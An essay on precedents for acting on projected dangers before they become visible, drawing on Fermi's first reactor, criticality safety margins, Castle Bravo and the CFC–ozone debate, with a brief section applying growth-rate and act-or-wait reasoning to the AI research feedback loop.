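# Precedents for acting on model projections before growth becomes visible

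## Three ways a danger can grow before anyone sees it

Acting on a projection means taking a precaution because a model predicts harm, before anyone can observe it. Engineers and governments have faced this choice repeatedly since the 1940s. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 could not safely test their calculations by starting a runaway chain reaction. In the 1970s the United States restricted spray-can gases because chemists calculated that the gases would thin the ozone layer, and it began vaccinating its population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Early in 2020 many governments had warnings of what COVID-19 might do but waited to act until the epidemic was obvious. The same choice now arises with artificial intelligence, because AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems.

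*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) defines a forecast as an unconditional prediction and a projection as a description of what would happen if certain conditions held. "A million people will die by June" is a forecast, while "A million people would die by June if nobody changed their behaviour" is a projection. Modellers usually assign no probability to the condition. According to the glossary in *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely".

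The difference matters most when people look back on a decision. If a projection assumes that nobody acts, but frightens people into acting, a different outcome doesn't prove it wrong. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes such a case in 2020, when the epidemic diverged from the worst-case projections once the American and British governments acted.

### Why nobody sees it

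An epidemic can be invisible because it is still small. A few dozen infections in a city of millions don't noticeably change hospital statistics, and each day's infections show up there only later. Trudi Lang and Rafael Ramirez of Oxford's Saïd Business School illustrate the problem with a pond in which one lily appears on the first day and the number doubles daily. Lilies cover half the pond on day 47 and all of it on day 48. On day 41, a week before the end, they cover less than 1% of it, and someone looking at the pond would see no cause for concern. Lang and Ramirez argue that leaders tend to treat such growth as linear, so they act too late and then overshoot.

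Unlike the lilies, which were multiplying all along, a nuclear reactor below its threshold contains nothing that grows by itself. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, each of which may split another atom. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one in the next generation, every chain dies out. A training text reproduced in Nuclear Power Training's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives the example of a reactor where that average is 0.6. An outside source adds 100 neutrons per generation, and the total climbs to 250 and stays there.

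The resting level equals the source divided by one minus the average. With the same source, an average of 0.9 gives 1,000 neutrons and 0.99 gives 10,000. At exactly 1 there is no resting level, and above 1 the population grows even without the source. A steady reading alone therefore doesn't show how close the reactor is to the threshold. A level of 250 could come from a source of 100 in a reactor at 0.6, which is far from the threshold, or from a source of 2.5 in a reactor at 0.99, which is very near it. To tell these apart, the operators have to know the source or calculate the average.

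A danger can also grow unseen, without multiplying or crossing a threshold, when its effects lag behind its cause. Greenhouse gases are an example, even though their buildup can be measured. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. That year, a US National Academy of Sciences panel thought it quite possible that the oceans would absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*). The warming would still come, and carbon dioxide levels, once raised, would take centuries to fall. Verner Suomi warned in the report's foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

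Watching for the harm itself works badly in all three situations. It is better to watch an epidemic's growth rate, a reactor's distance from the threshold, and the stock of gas accumulated in the atmosphere. Real dangers also mix these types. A disease that arrives in a mostly immune population behaves like the reactor at 0.6. Each imported case sets off a short chain of infections that dies out, until immunity wanes far enough for the chains to keep going.

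### How fast it grows

The average that decides between dying out and growing is the multiplication factor, written k. In a reactor it is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, as the University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines it. Physicists call a reactor subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and supercritical when k is above 1. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the reproduction number, R: the average number of people each infected person infects. If a process starts with N0 events, then after n generations it has

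N = N0 × k^n

Small differences in k, the average number of new events each event causes, have large effects when k is near 1. After fifty generations, a hundred events grow to about 11,700 if k is 1.1 but shrink to fewer than one if k is 0.9.

The formula counts generations, and a decision-maker lives by the calendar. The reproduction number contains no information about how quickly cases mount through time, as *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* explains. What connects the two is the generation time, T: how long one trip around the loop takes, such as from one person's infection to the infections that person causes. A study of mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, sets out the relationship for the simple case in which every generation lasts equally long.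 There R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate, and the number of cases doubles every ln 2 / r. Solving the first equation for r and putting the result into the second gives

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln k

At k = 1.1, the number doubles about every 7.3 generations. That takes about 73 days if a generation lasts ten days, and about 7 days if it lasts one. Two outbreaks with the same reproduction number can therefore differ tenfold in the time they leave for a response. In a reactor, most generations last a tiny fraction of a second, and people can control the reaction only because a small share of the neutrons emerges seconds late.

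During any delay the process grows by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

The delay must include the time until the event appears in the data, the time officials spend deciding, and the time the precaution takes to work. Over 30 days, the process with ten-day generations grows by a third, while the one with one-day generations grows to more than 17 times its original size.

### Acting now or waiting

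*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes a simple rule that weather forecasters have for precautions. Someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L that will occur with probability p should pay whenever p × L exceeds C. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, any probability above 10% is enough to justify it. Someone who follows this rule will take many precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, so an unnecessary precaution is weak evidence of a bad decision.

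That rule applies when the choice is between acting now and never acting. Often the choice is between acting now and acting later, so the relevant loss is only the extra harm from waiting, D. As a first approximation, acting early is worthwhile when p × D exceeds C.

The approximation ignores what one might learn in the meantime. Suppose that waiting will show for certain whether the danger is real, and that the precaution costs C whenever one takes it. Acting now costs C in every case. Waiting costs C + D if the danger is real and nothing if it is not, which averages p × (C + D). Comparing the two, acting now is better when

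p × D > (1 − p) × C

The right-hand side is the value of the information, which is the probability that the danger is unreal multiplied by the money that finding out would save. When p is small, this is close to C, so the approximation introduces little error. If waiting would expose only half of the false alarms, the information would be worth half as much, and the case for acting early would be stronger.

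Suppose a model gives a one-in-five chance that a process is growing with k = 1.1. Otherwise, the process will fade away harmlessly. Stopping it costs $10 million, whether that happens today or next month. If the process is growing, it will cause $5 million in damage even if someone stops it today, and the damage rises in proportion to its size. If no one stops it, the damage will eventually far exceed the cost of stopping it. Decisive evidence will arrive in 30 days.

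| | Ten-day generations | One-day generations |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over 30 days | 1.33 times | 17.4 times |
| Extra damage from waiting, if the danger is real (D) | $1.7 million | $82 million |
| Expected extra damage (0.2 × D) | $0.3 million | $16.4 million |
| Value of the information (0.8 × $10 million) | $8 million | $8 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Act now |

The columns differ only in generation time, which reverses the decision. With one-day generations, waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence arrives within about 23 days; with ten-day generations, the limit is about 230 days. Runge and colleagues treat information as valuable to a decision-maker when it could change which action is best. By that standard, someone who did not know the generation time should measure it before trying to refine the one-in-five estimate.

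Some precautions are hard to undo, and economists who study investment hold that an irreversible commitment with an uncertain payoff should meet a higher standard, because being able to wait has value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) summarises that literature and adds a middle course, a small trial that provides information and leaves the larger decision open. But harm can be irreversible too. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974, in work that *Metis AI* (2026) summarises, that it is valuable to remain able to change course as new information comes in. A government loses some of that ability if it lets carbon dioxide build up, just as it does if it spends its budget on the wrong remedy. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to wait only when the precaution is harder to undo than the harm.

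Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the warning system raised false alarms on 8% of the uneventful days. For someone who mainly wanted to avoid a disastrous month, the best rate was 23%. Roulston and Smith (2004) give a reason to allow fewer false alarms. People stop heeding warnings that keep proving false, so it can be better to warn only when the probability is higher than C/L, the ratio of the precaution's cost to the loss.

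Both results concern recurring warnings. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days, but nobody has such a record for the first reactor or a new virus. For these, the probability in the formula is partly a judgement, and much of the dispute over acting early is about that number.

### The feedback loop in AI research

The idea that AI might feed its own growth dates back to at least 1959, when the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one. He gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky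 notes that many people have since questioned that inference. Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, or the AI research feedback loop, often even when humans still do most of the work.

The quantities that describe epidemics and reactors also apply to AI, though imperfectly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, borrows the term "generation time" and finds that AI has many feedback loops of very different lengths. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing new chip-making machinery takes decades. The simplest models it reviews also have a threshold. Each doubling of an AI system's capability takes less time than the one before only if doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement.

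It is unclear which of the three applies to AI. The gains from using AI in AI research might already be compounding but still be too small to distinguish from ordinary progress. AI might instead be speeding up research by too little for the speed-up to compound. Or a lab might already have done the decisive research, with its effects visible only in the next generation of models.

Economists have begun to apply the act-or-wait comparison to AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the value of pausing development for a month depends on how productive safety research will be, which nobody knows in advance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They consider it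 plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Earlier decisions about reactors, ozone, epidemics and climate may help to show what such a projection would have to establish before it justified costly precautions.

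## The first reactor and nuclear safety margins, 1942 to today

In the autumn of 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were stacking uranium and graphite in a rackets court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. They wanted to produce the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. This required a minimum number of layers, but with too many the reaction could run out of control in the middle of a large city. They therefore had to work out where the threshold lay before the pile reached it.

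Chicago Pile-1 was the thirty-first pile built by Enrico Fermi's group, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. The first thirty were too small to sustain a reaction, but they let the physicists measure the multiplication factor k for different arrangements of the materials. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the declassified report on the work, put k at about 1.04 for lumps of uranium oxide in graphite and 1.07 for lumps of uranium metal. Those figures are for an infinitely large lattice. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, which lowers k, but a larger pile loses a smaller share of them, so whether the pile would work depended on its size. The group planned a sphere 26 feet (8 metres) across, or about 75 layers of brick.

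According to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the US Army was negotiating with the chemical company DuPont to build a full-scale plant before the first reactor had been shown to work. The plant, based on the same principles, became the $350 million Hanford works.

### Finding the threshold from below

Since a single steady neutron count doesn't show how near a reactor is to critical, Fermi compared counts from the same pile as it grew. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, credit him with establishing the method, which laboratories still use. It rests on the factor M by which a subcritical pile multiplies the neutrons from its source:

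M = 1 / (1 − k)

Between k = 0.9 and k = 0.99 the reading rises tenfold, which any counter would detect. But M approaches infinity as the pile nears criticality, so its curve is hard to extrapolate. Its inverse, 1/M, equals 1 − k, so it falls from 0.1 at k = 0.9 to 0.01 at k = 0.99 and reaches zero when the pile goes critical. The builders can plot 1/M against the number of layers and extend the line to estimate where it will reach zero. Each time the reading doubles, they have covered half of the remaining distance to criticality.

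The pile also responds more slowly as it approaches the threshold. After each change, the neutron count takes about 1/(1 − k) generations to get most of the way to its new level, which is 10 generations at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. Fermi noticed that the count took a long time to settle when the pile was just below critical.

At Chicago the neutron source was the uranium itself, whose atoms occasionally split on their own. Every night the group left indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. Even in a lattice with a factor of exactly 1, the reading at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius. To correct for this, Fermi divided the squared radius by the reading and used the quotient in place of 1/M. The last column below comes from extending a straight line through each value and the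 one in the row above it.

| Layers built | Reading at the centre (counts per minute) | Squared radius ÷ reading | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi drew a curve through all his points, and it reached zero at about layer 56. Before the pile had half that many layers, a straight-line projection already gave layer 48. All the early estimates were too low because the quotient he plotted fell more slowly as the pile grew. These errors were on the safe side, since anyone who relied on such an estimate would have become careful earlier than necessary.

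A critical mass extrapolated from smaller masses can be too high, which is the unsafe direction. Such estimates become reliable only near the critical mass, where mistakes are also most dangerous. Hutchinson and colleagues reanalyzed measurements that Los Alamos made in 1944 and 1945 on spheres of enriched uranium metal weighing up to 14 to 15 kg. Estimates from the smallest spheres varied widely. The two best readings gave a critical mass of 50.8 ± 2.5 kg for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235. The modern value is 46.4 kg, so anyone relying on the estimate would have reached criticality sooner than expected.

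Fermi's group put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile well before it reached the critical layer. Once a day they carefully removed the strips to take a measurement. They stopped building at layer 57, one past the threshold and about 18 fewer than planned.

The plan had been too pessimistic, partly because the graphite and uranium were slightly better than the earlier experiments suggested. Fermi concluded afterwards that those experiments had underestimated the multiplication factors by 0.003 or 0.004. Though small, this error was five to seven times as large as the amount by which the finished pile's multiplication factor exceeded 1 when it ran. The readings taken layer by layer kept the error from mattering.

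### The run of 2 December 1942

The group assembled on a Wednesday morning. According to the Department of Energy's account, one set of control rods worked automatically. An emergency rod hung on a rope tied to the balcony, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut the rope with an axe. George Weil moved another rod by hand. Three more men stood on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

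Weil drew his rod out six inches or a foot at a time. At each step the neutron count rose, then levelled off at the spot on the chart where Fermi had predicted it would. Each step tested the model closer to the point where the group would have to rely on it. Late in the morning the automatic rod slammed into the pile because its trip level was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

At 3:25 p.m. (the official time is now 3:36), Weil pulled the rod out another foot. Fermi told Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago project, that this time the trace would climb without leveling off. It did, and the group watched for 28 minutes before Fermi ordered the emergency rod back in. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The pile reached half a watt, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

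According to Fermi's report, the neutron level doubled about every minute. Popular accounts often give a doubling time of two minutes, but in the report two minutes is the "relaxation time", in which the level grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

One can fairly question whether the run was a reasonable risk. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb programme, wanted the experiment done outside the city, but construction of the building for it fell behind. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have had to refuse. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online essay from If Anyone Builds It that retells these details, argues that Fermi's understanding of the physics prevented a disaster and that visible safety measures had little to do with it. Fermi's group did understand the process, but it also had the axe and the cadmium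 solution ready in case it was wrong, and the essay gives these precautions too little credit.

A better objection in the essay is that some unknown effect might have appeared only at high neutron intensities and pushed k up faster than anyone could respond. The group's measurements below the threshold could not rule this out, because it had made them all at low intensity. But the group could limit the power. It stopped at half a watt and waited ten days before running the pile at 200 watts.

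### Delayed neutrons and the 0.65% margin

Most of the neutrons from a split uranium atom emerge at once, and physicists call them prompt. The delayed ones, which give people time to control a reactor, come from the fragments seconds afterwards. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training course on Canadian power reactors, puts the delayed share at 0.65%. A generation of prompt neutrons lasts 0.001 seconds in such a reactor, while the delayed ones take about 13 seconds. The average is

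0.9935 × 0.001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

A tiny minority of neutrons thus makes the average generation 85 times longer. When k is slightly above 1, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e is the generation time divided by k − 1. At k = 1.001, that is 85 seconds, and the power doubles in 59 seconds. If all the neutrons were prompt, the power would grow by a factor of e in one second and double in 0.7 seconds. After ten seconds, the power would have risen about 12% in the real reactor and 22,000-fold in one with only prompt neutrons. According to the course, even fast shutdown systems need about a second to take effect.

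The same arithmetic gives a relaxation time of about 2.4 minutes for k = 1.0006, close to the two minutes that Fermi reported. Without delayed neutrons it would have been under two seconds, and Hilberry might not have had time to use his axe. With them, Fermi found the pile easy to hold steady. When a control strip was one centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. An operator could keep the power level by adjusting the strip now and then, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure, which affect how many neutrons the air absorbs.

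This grace has a limit. Suppose that each neutron leads on average to exactly one in the next generation. Only 0.9935 of those are prompt, so the prompt neutrons on their own would die out, and the population has to wait for the late arrivals to top it up. If k rises, the wait governs how fast the power can grow. But once k × 0.9935 exceeds 1, the prompt neutrons multiply without any help and the waiting ends. That happens at

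k = 1 / 0.9935 ≈ 1.0065

Engineers call a reactor prompt critical when k is about 0.65% above the level at which the reactor just sustains itself. Beyond that point, the reaction grows at a rate set by the prompt neutrons. A rough calculation from Fermi's figures suggests that his planned sphere, built to its full 26 feet and with every strip removed, would have had a k of around 1.01, which is beyond prompt critical. The group did not intend to follow the plan without checking k as they built, but the estimate gives some idea of how important the nightly foil measurements were.

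*CANDU Fundamentals* estimates that the neutron multiplication factor, k, went about 0.025 past prompt critical at Chernobyl in 1986. Power rose from a low level to a hundred times the reactor's full rating in less than two seconds. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes a case with an excess of 0.012 and much shorter neutron generations. Without delayed neutrons, power in that case would grow about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth of a second.

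Prompt criticality is still a less abrupt threshold than one might infer from such numbers. The growth time shortens steadily on both sides of it, as the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains, and the name is a convenient marker for where the fast timescale takes over. Some research reactors, such as the TRIGA type, have fuel designed for crossing this point, and their operators do so deliberately to produce short pulses.

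The 0.65% figure is for uranium-235, and the share of neutrons that are delayed varies by isotope. *Lecture 17 notes*, from a nuclear engineering course at Brigham Young University, lists it as 0.64% for uranium-235 and 0.2% for plutonium-239, so the margin with plutonium is less than a third as large.

### Accidents at Los Alamos and in processing plants

*Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) points out that a bomb runs on prompt neutrons alone. The scientists designing one at Los Alamos needed to know critical masses that they couldn't yet get from theory. According to the laboratory's introductory lectures, the calculated values were uncertain and only a test would settle them. Staff ran the tests by bringing pieces of uranium or plutonium together and watching the neutron count, often while standing next to the material. Hutchinson and colleagues describe four accidents in 1945 and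 1946.

The first incident involved an assembly called Dragon, which was deliberately taken past prompt critical for an instant at a time. A typical burst produced about 10^11 fissions. In February 1945, one burst produced 60,000 times as many, and the uranium blistered and swelled. In the second incident, in June, a team filled a tank with water around a plastic box holding 35 kg of enriched uranium. Water leaked into the box and slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium, and the assembly went critical before the tank was full. It shut itself down as the water boiled and drained. Nobody died in either incident, and nobody at the time classed them as criticality accidents.

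The next two accidents were fatal. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide blocks around a 6.2 kg ball of plutonium to reflect escaping neutrons back into it. A block slipped from his hand and fell onto the assembly. He pushed it away at once, but he had already received a fatal dose and died 28 days later. In 1946 Louis Slotin, who is listed among those present at Chicago in December 1942, was demonstrating the same core to colleagues, using a screwdriver to hold up one edge of a beryllium shell. The shell slipped shut. He pulled it off quickly but died nine days later.

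Hutchinson and colleagues caution against calling this sloppy work, because of the wartime pressure and because nobody could then calculate such arrangements accurately. But better calculations would not have saved Daghlian or Slotin. Both knew they were working close to the threshold. A single slip of the hand could push the assembly past it, and with plutonium the delayed neutrons gave very little time to correct the mistake.

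After Slotin's death, Los Alamos moved its critical experiments to a separate site and wrote rules for them. Staff had to work by remote control unless it would take several independent, improbable accidents at once to make the assembly go critical. They had to predict the critical point from subcritical readings, as Fermi had, and bring material together slowly enough for a person to respond. Each experiment needed written procedures and two independent devices that could stop the reaction. Only one later experimental accident of this kind has killed anyone in the United States.

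In a chemical plant, nobody is trying to approach criticality, so nobody plots a curve towards it. Uranium or plutonium in solution also takes the shape of whatever vessel it ends up in. *Nuclear Safety Guide* (Thomas, 1978) lists seven accidents in American and British processing plants between June 1958 and August 1970, five of them in the first four years.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the standard compilation by a joint American and Russian team, describes the circumstances of each known case. Its abstract gives a total of sixty accidental excursions in plants, reactors and experiments. One lesson from the plants was that every accident had several causes. An outsider shared this lesson with internet network operators in a mailing-list post, *DOE Review of Criticality Accidents* (2001).

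On 30 September 1999, an accidental chain reaction started at a uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Three workers were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor, using uranium far more enriched than the plant usually handled. The approved procedure used a dissolving vessel and then a tall, narrow column, which would let enough neutrons escape to prevent a chain reaction. The company's own unauthorised instructions had already replaced the dissolving vessel with steel buckets. To save more time, the workers also skipped the column and poured the solution into a wide tank surrounded by a jacket of cooling water. The tank's limit was 2.4 kg of uranium, but it held about 16 kg when the reaction started. The reaction continued intermittently for some 20 hours, until workers drained the jacket, whose water had been reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two of the three men died.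 Police arrested six people, according to a headline in the reading list of the University of Idaho's *Criticality safety*.

### How today's rules keep a process below the threshold

The basic American standard for work with uranium and plutonium outside reactors is ANSI/ANS-8.1. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Materials Outside Reactors* (2014), reaffirmed in 2018. As in earlier editions, the central requirement is that before anyone starts a new operation or changes an old one, someone must establish that the whole process will stay subcritical in normal use and in every credible abnormal condition.

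That puts the burden on those who want to proceed, who must first imagine what could go wrong. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Preparing Criticality Safety Evaluations* (2007) tell analysts to inspect the equipment, if it exists, and to consider events such as a sprinkler going off or a storage rack collapsing. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance, *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle*, an abnormal condition that nobody has thought of counts as a failure to meet the requirement, but nobody will know about the failure until somebody thinks of the condition or it happens.

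Under the double contingency principle, which descends from the first Los Alamos rule, a designer should arrange the process so that an accident would take at least two "unlikely, independent, and concurrent changes in process conditions". The principle depends mostly on those three adjectives, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft discusses them one at a time.

An unlikely change is one that should occur rarely or never in the plant's lifetime. If it keeps happening, the design is deficient. Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more probable. At Tokaimura, workers bypassed both the mass limit and the vessel of safe shape to save time, so the two barriers were not independent. The draft says that related actions by one person will generally not be independent enough.

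Two failures are "concurrent" if the first is still in place when the second occurs, even if they began at different times. Safety therefore depends on how quickly someone notices and repairs the first. For example, if each of two independent barriers fails once in ten years on average, and staff find and fix each failure within a day, both will be down together about once in 18,000 years. If failures go unnoticed for a year, the same two barriers will be down together about once in 50 years.

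ANSI/ANS-8.1 recommends the principle rather than requiring it, because some processes offer only one thing to control. The regulator requires it for new plants but allows rare exceptions. The number of controls a plant needs depends on how many routes lead to criticality, so one may be enough or it may need many.

Among barriers, the regulator prefers equipment to instructions, passive equipment to equipment that has to act, and control by geometry to other controls. A mass limit works as long as people weigh the material correctly and remember what is already in the tank. A sufficiently narrow pipe leaks too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction even if people make those mistakes, provided that the designers allowed for the strongest solution it might hold and for anything nearby that could reflect neutrons. Pruvost and Paxton (1996), in *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide*, add that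 controls should be convenient. People get round awkward controls, so a good layout makes the proper way of working the easy way, which was not the case at Tokaimura.

Someone still has to establish that a given vessel, full of a given solution, is subcritical. In the 1950s, people did this mainly by experiment and applied a generous safety factor. By 1978, Thomas reported in a guide that computer calculations were extending experimental data and even replacing them. Pruvost and Paxton found that the previous two decades had added little new experimental information and a great deal of computing. Most plants now rely on a calculated k to assess conditions that nobody will ever test.

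Before relying on a computer code, analysts test it on benchmark experiments, real assemblies that laboratories brought exactly to criticality, so the code should give a multiplication factor of 1 for each. If it gives 0.995 on average, it has a bias of 0.005 and makes assemblies look safer than they are. The benchmarks should resemble the process being analyzed, with similar materials, shapes and neutron speeds. Where none does, analysts may extrapolate from existing benchmarks, and they have tools to estimate how relevant a benchmark is to a new case. The regulator does not accept calculations outside the range in which the code has been validated.

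Good agreement with a benchmark can also mean less than it appears to. Lady Godiva was a bare sphere of enriched uranium that went critical at Los Alamos in the 1950s, and modern nuclear data reproduce its critical mass very well. Hutchinson and colleagues say this is no surprise, since physicists have typically adjusted the data to match it.

The last step is to set a ceiling, the upper subcritical limit:

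upper subcritical limit = 1 − bias − uncertainty − administrative margin

The uncertainty covers the statistical spread in the comparison with benchmarks. The administrative margin, often 0.05, is for whatever the comparison missed. With a bias of 0.005 and an uncertainty of 0.010, the ceiling is

1 − 0.005 − 0.010 − 0.050 = 0.935

The analyst then calculates k for the worst credible condition, adds the uncertainty of that calculation, and checks that the total is below 0.935. A tank with a total of 0.94 would fail, even though the best estimate of its k is well below the critical value of 1.

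A margin of 0.05 is more than ten times the error in the multiplication factors that Fermi's group started with, and nearly eight times the distance from critical to prompt critical in uranium-235. The figure is a judgement about how wrong a validated calculation might still be, since no theory yields it, and the regulator has to approve it. Pruvost and Paxton acknowledge that no plant can devote unlimited effort to working out its margin of safety exactly.

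The field also mostly does without probabilities. The Department of Energy's guidelines define "unlikely" by engineering judgement, because statistics are seldom good enough to justify a number. When the regulator was revising its rules, the industry asked it not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. A narrower tank or a smaller batch usually costs little compared with the loss from a death and a closed plant, so the expected loss exceeds the precaution's cost across a wide range of probabilities, and people don't have to agree on the exact one. The lack of probabilities would be a serious weakness if the precautions were expensive.

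The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last American criticality accident to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. The society credits this good record to the standards, along with sturdier designs, better oversight and the sharing of lessons from past accidents. All of these arrived over the same decades, so the record can't show how much of the improvement came from calculated margins.

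### Castle Bravo, 1954

A margin for error protects more reliably against a wrong number in a calculation than against a process the calculation left out. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with about three times the force its designers had expected.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* explains the mistake. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would feed the explosion, but they treated lithium-7 as inert. In fact, the very fast neutrons inside the bomb also broke up lithium-7, producing tritium, a potent fusion fuel. More precise figures for lithium-6 would not have corrected the error.

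Checking against earlier results would not have helped much either. The first large hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in 1952, did not rely on lithium, so it was a poor benchmark for one that did. The designers also had no equivalent of Fermi's layers, a series of smaller steps in which they might have noticed the discrepancy while it was still harmless. Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the danger zone the Americans had declared.

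## Ozone models and a swine flu warning, 1974 to 1987

Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the chemists who first projected damage to the ozone layer left out an important reaction. The United States still acted on the chemists' projection, and was right to. In 1976 it also acted on the projection of an influenza pandemic, which did not occur.

### The chlorine cycle

By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion spray cans a year that ran on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. CFCs also cooled refrigerators. The gases aren't flammable or toxic, and they react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where they eventually went.

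They published an answer in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. Rain doesn't wash CFCs out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere can't break them up. They drift upwards until, more than 20 km above the ground, harsher ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go through two reactions:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O3), then passes it to a free oxygen atom. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a chlorine atom that can repeat the cycle. The cycle pauses when the chlorine picks up hydrogen, usually from methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride, and it resumes when a hydroxyl molecule (OH) frees the chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it sinks back to the lower atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would harm people.

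Molina and Rowland calculated that a CFC molecule would last 40 to 150 years. If emissions are constant, a gas accumulates until

stock = yearly emissions × lifetime

The atmosphere then held about five years' worth of production, so even with constant emissions the stock would grow to roughly 10 to 30 times its 1974 level. American production had been growing by 8.7% a year. Molina and Rowland also warned that, because the gases take years to rise into the stratosphere, any ozone loss would keep getting worse for some time after it was detected, and recovery could take as long as the gases lasted.

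They also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases. Almost nothing was known about what might happen on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

In 1975 a federal task force concluded that the country would have to restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern. As in nuclear safety, this put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using them. The National Academy of Sciences was more hesitant. In two studies released in September 1976, which *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes, it broadly accepted the chemistry and expected some regulation to be necessary, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements.

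Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* recounts that the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed a phase-out of non-essential CFC uses under its control, and that in November 1976 the Consumer Product Safety Commission granted a petition to ban CFC sprays in products such as household cleaners. The agencies published the final rules on 17 March 1978, and manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most spray cans that October. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious.

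CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, which accounted for about half of American use. Manufacturers could switch to pumps or to cheap propellants such as butane. Refrigeration had no such ready substitute, and the ban did not cover it.

### Estimates that rose and fell

Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss then changed substantially. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that the National Research Council had raised its estimate from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, with half of the loss expected within 30 years. The council lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9% in *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), and in 1984 it estimated 2 to 4%.

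Estimates of ozone loss changed during these years because chemists kept remeasuring reactions outside the chlorine cycle, which was never in much doubt. In 1977 they found that a reaction producing hydroxyl was far faster than they had assumed. More hydroxyl would free more chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so the projected loss grew. A few years later they found that other reactions removed hydroxyl faster than they had thought, and the projected loss shrank.

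The small totals of the 1980s also hid large changes. The models still predicted that half the ozone at an altitude of about 40 km would disappear, but now also predicted small gains lower down, where most of the ozone is. The total was the difference between these two effects, so a modest error in either could change it a lot. Several models gave losses of 3.3 to 5.5%, but the uncertainty was larger than this range suggests because the models shared much of their chemistry.

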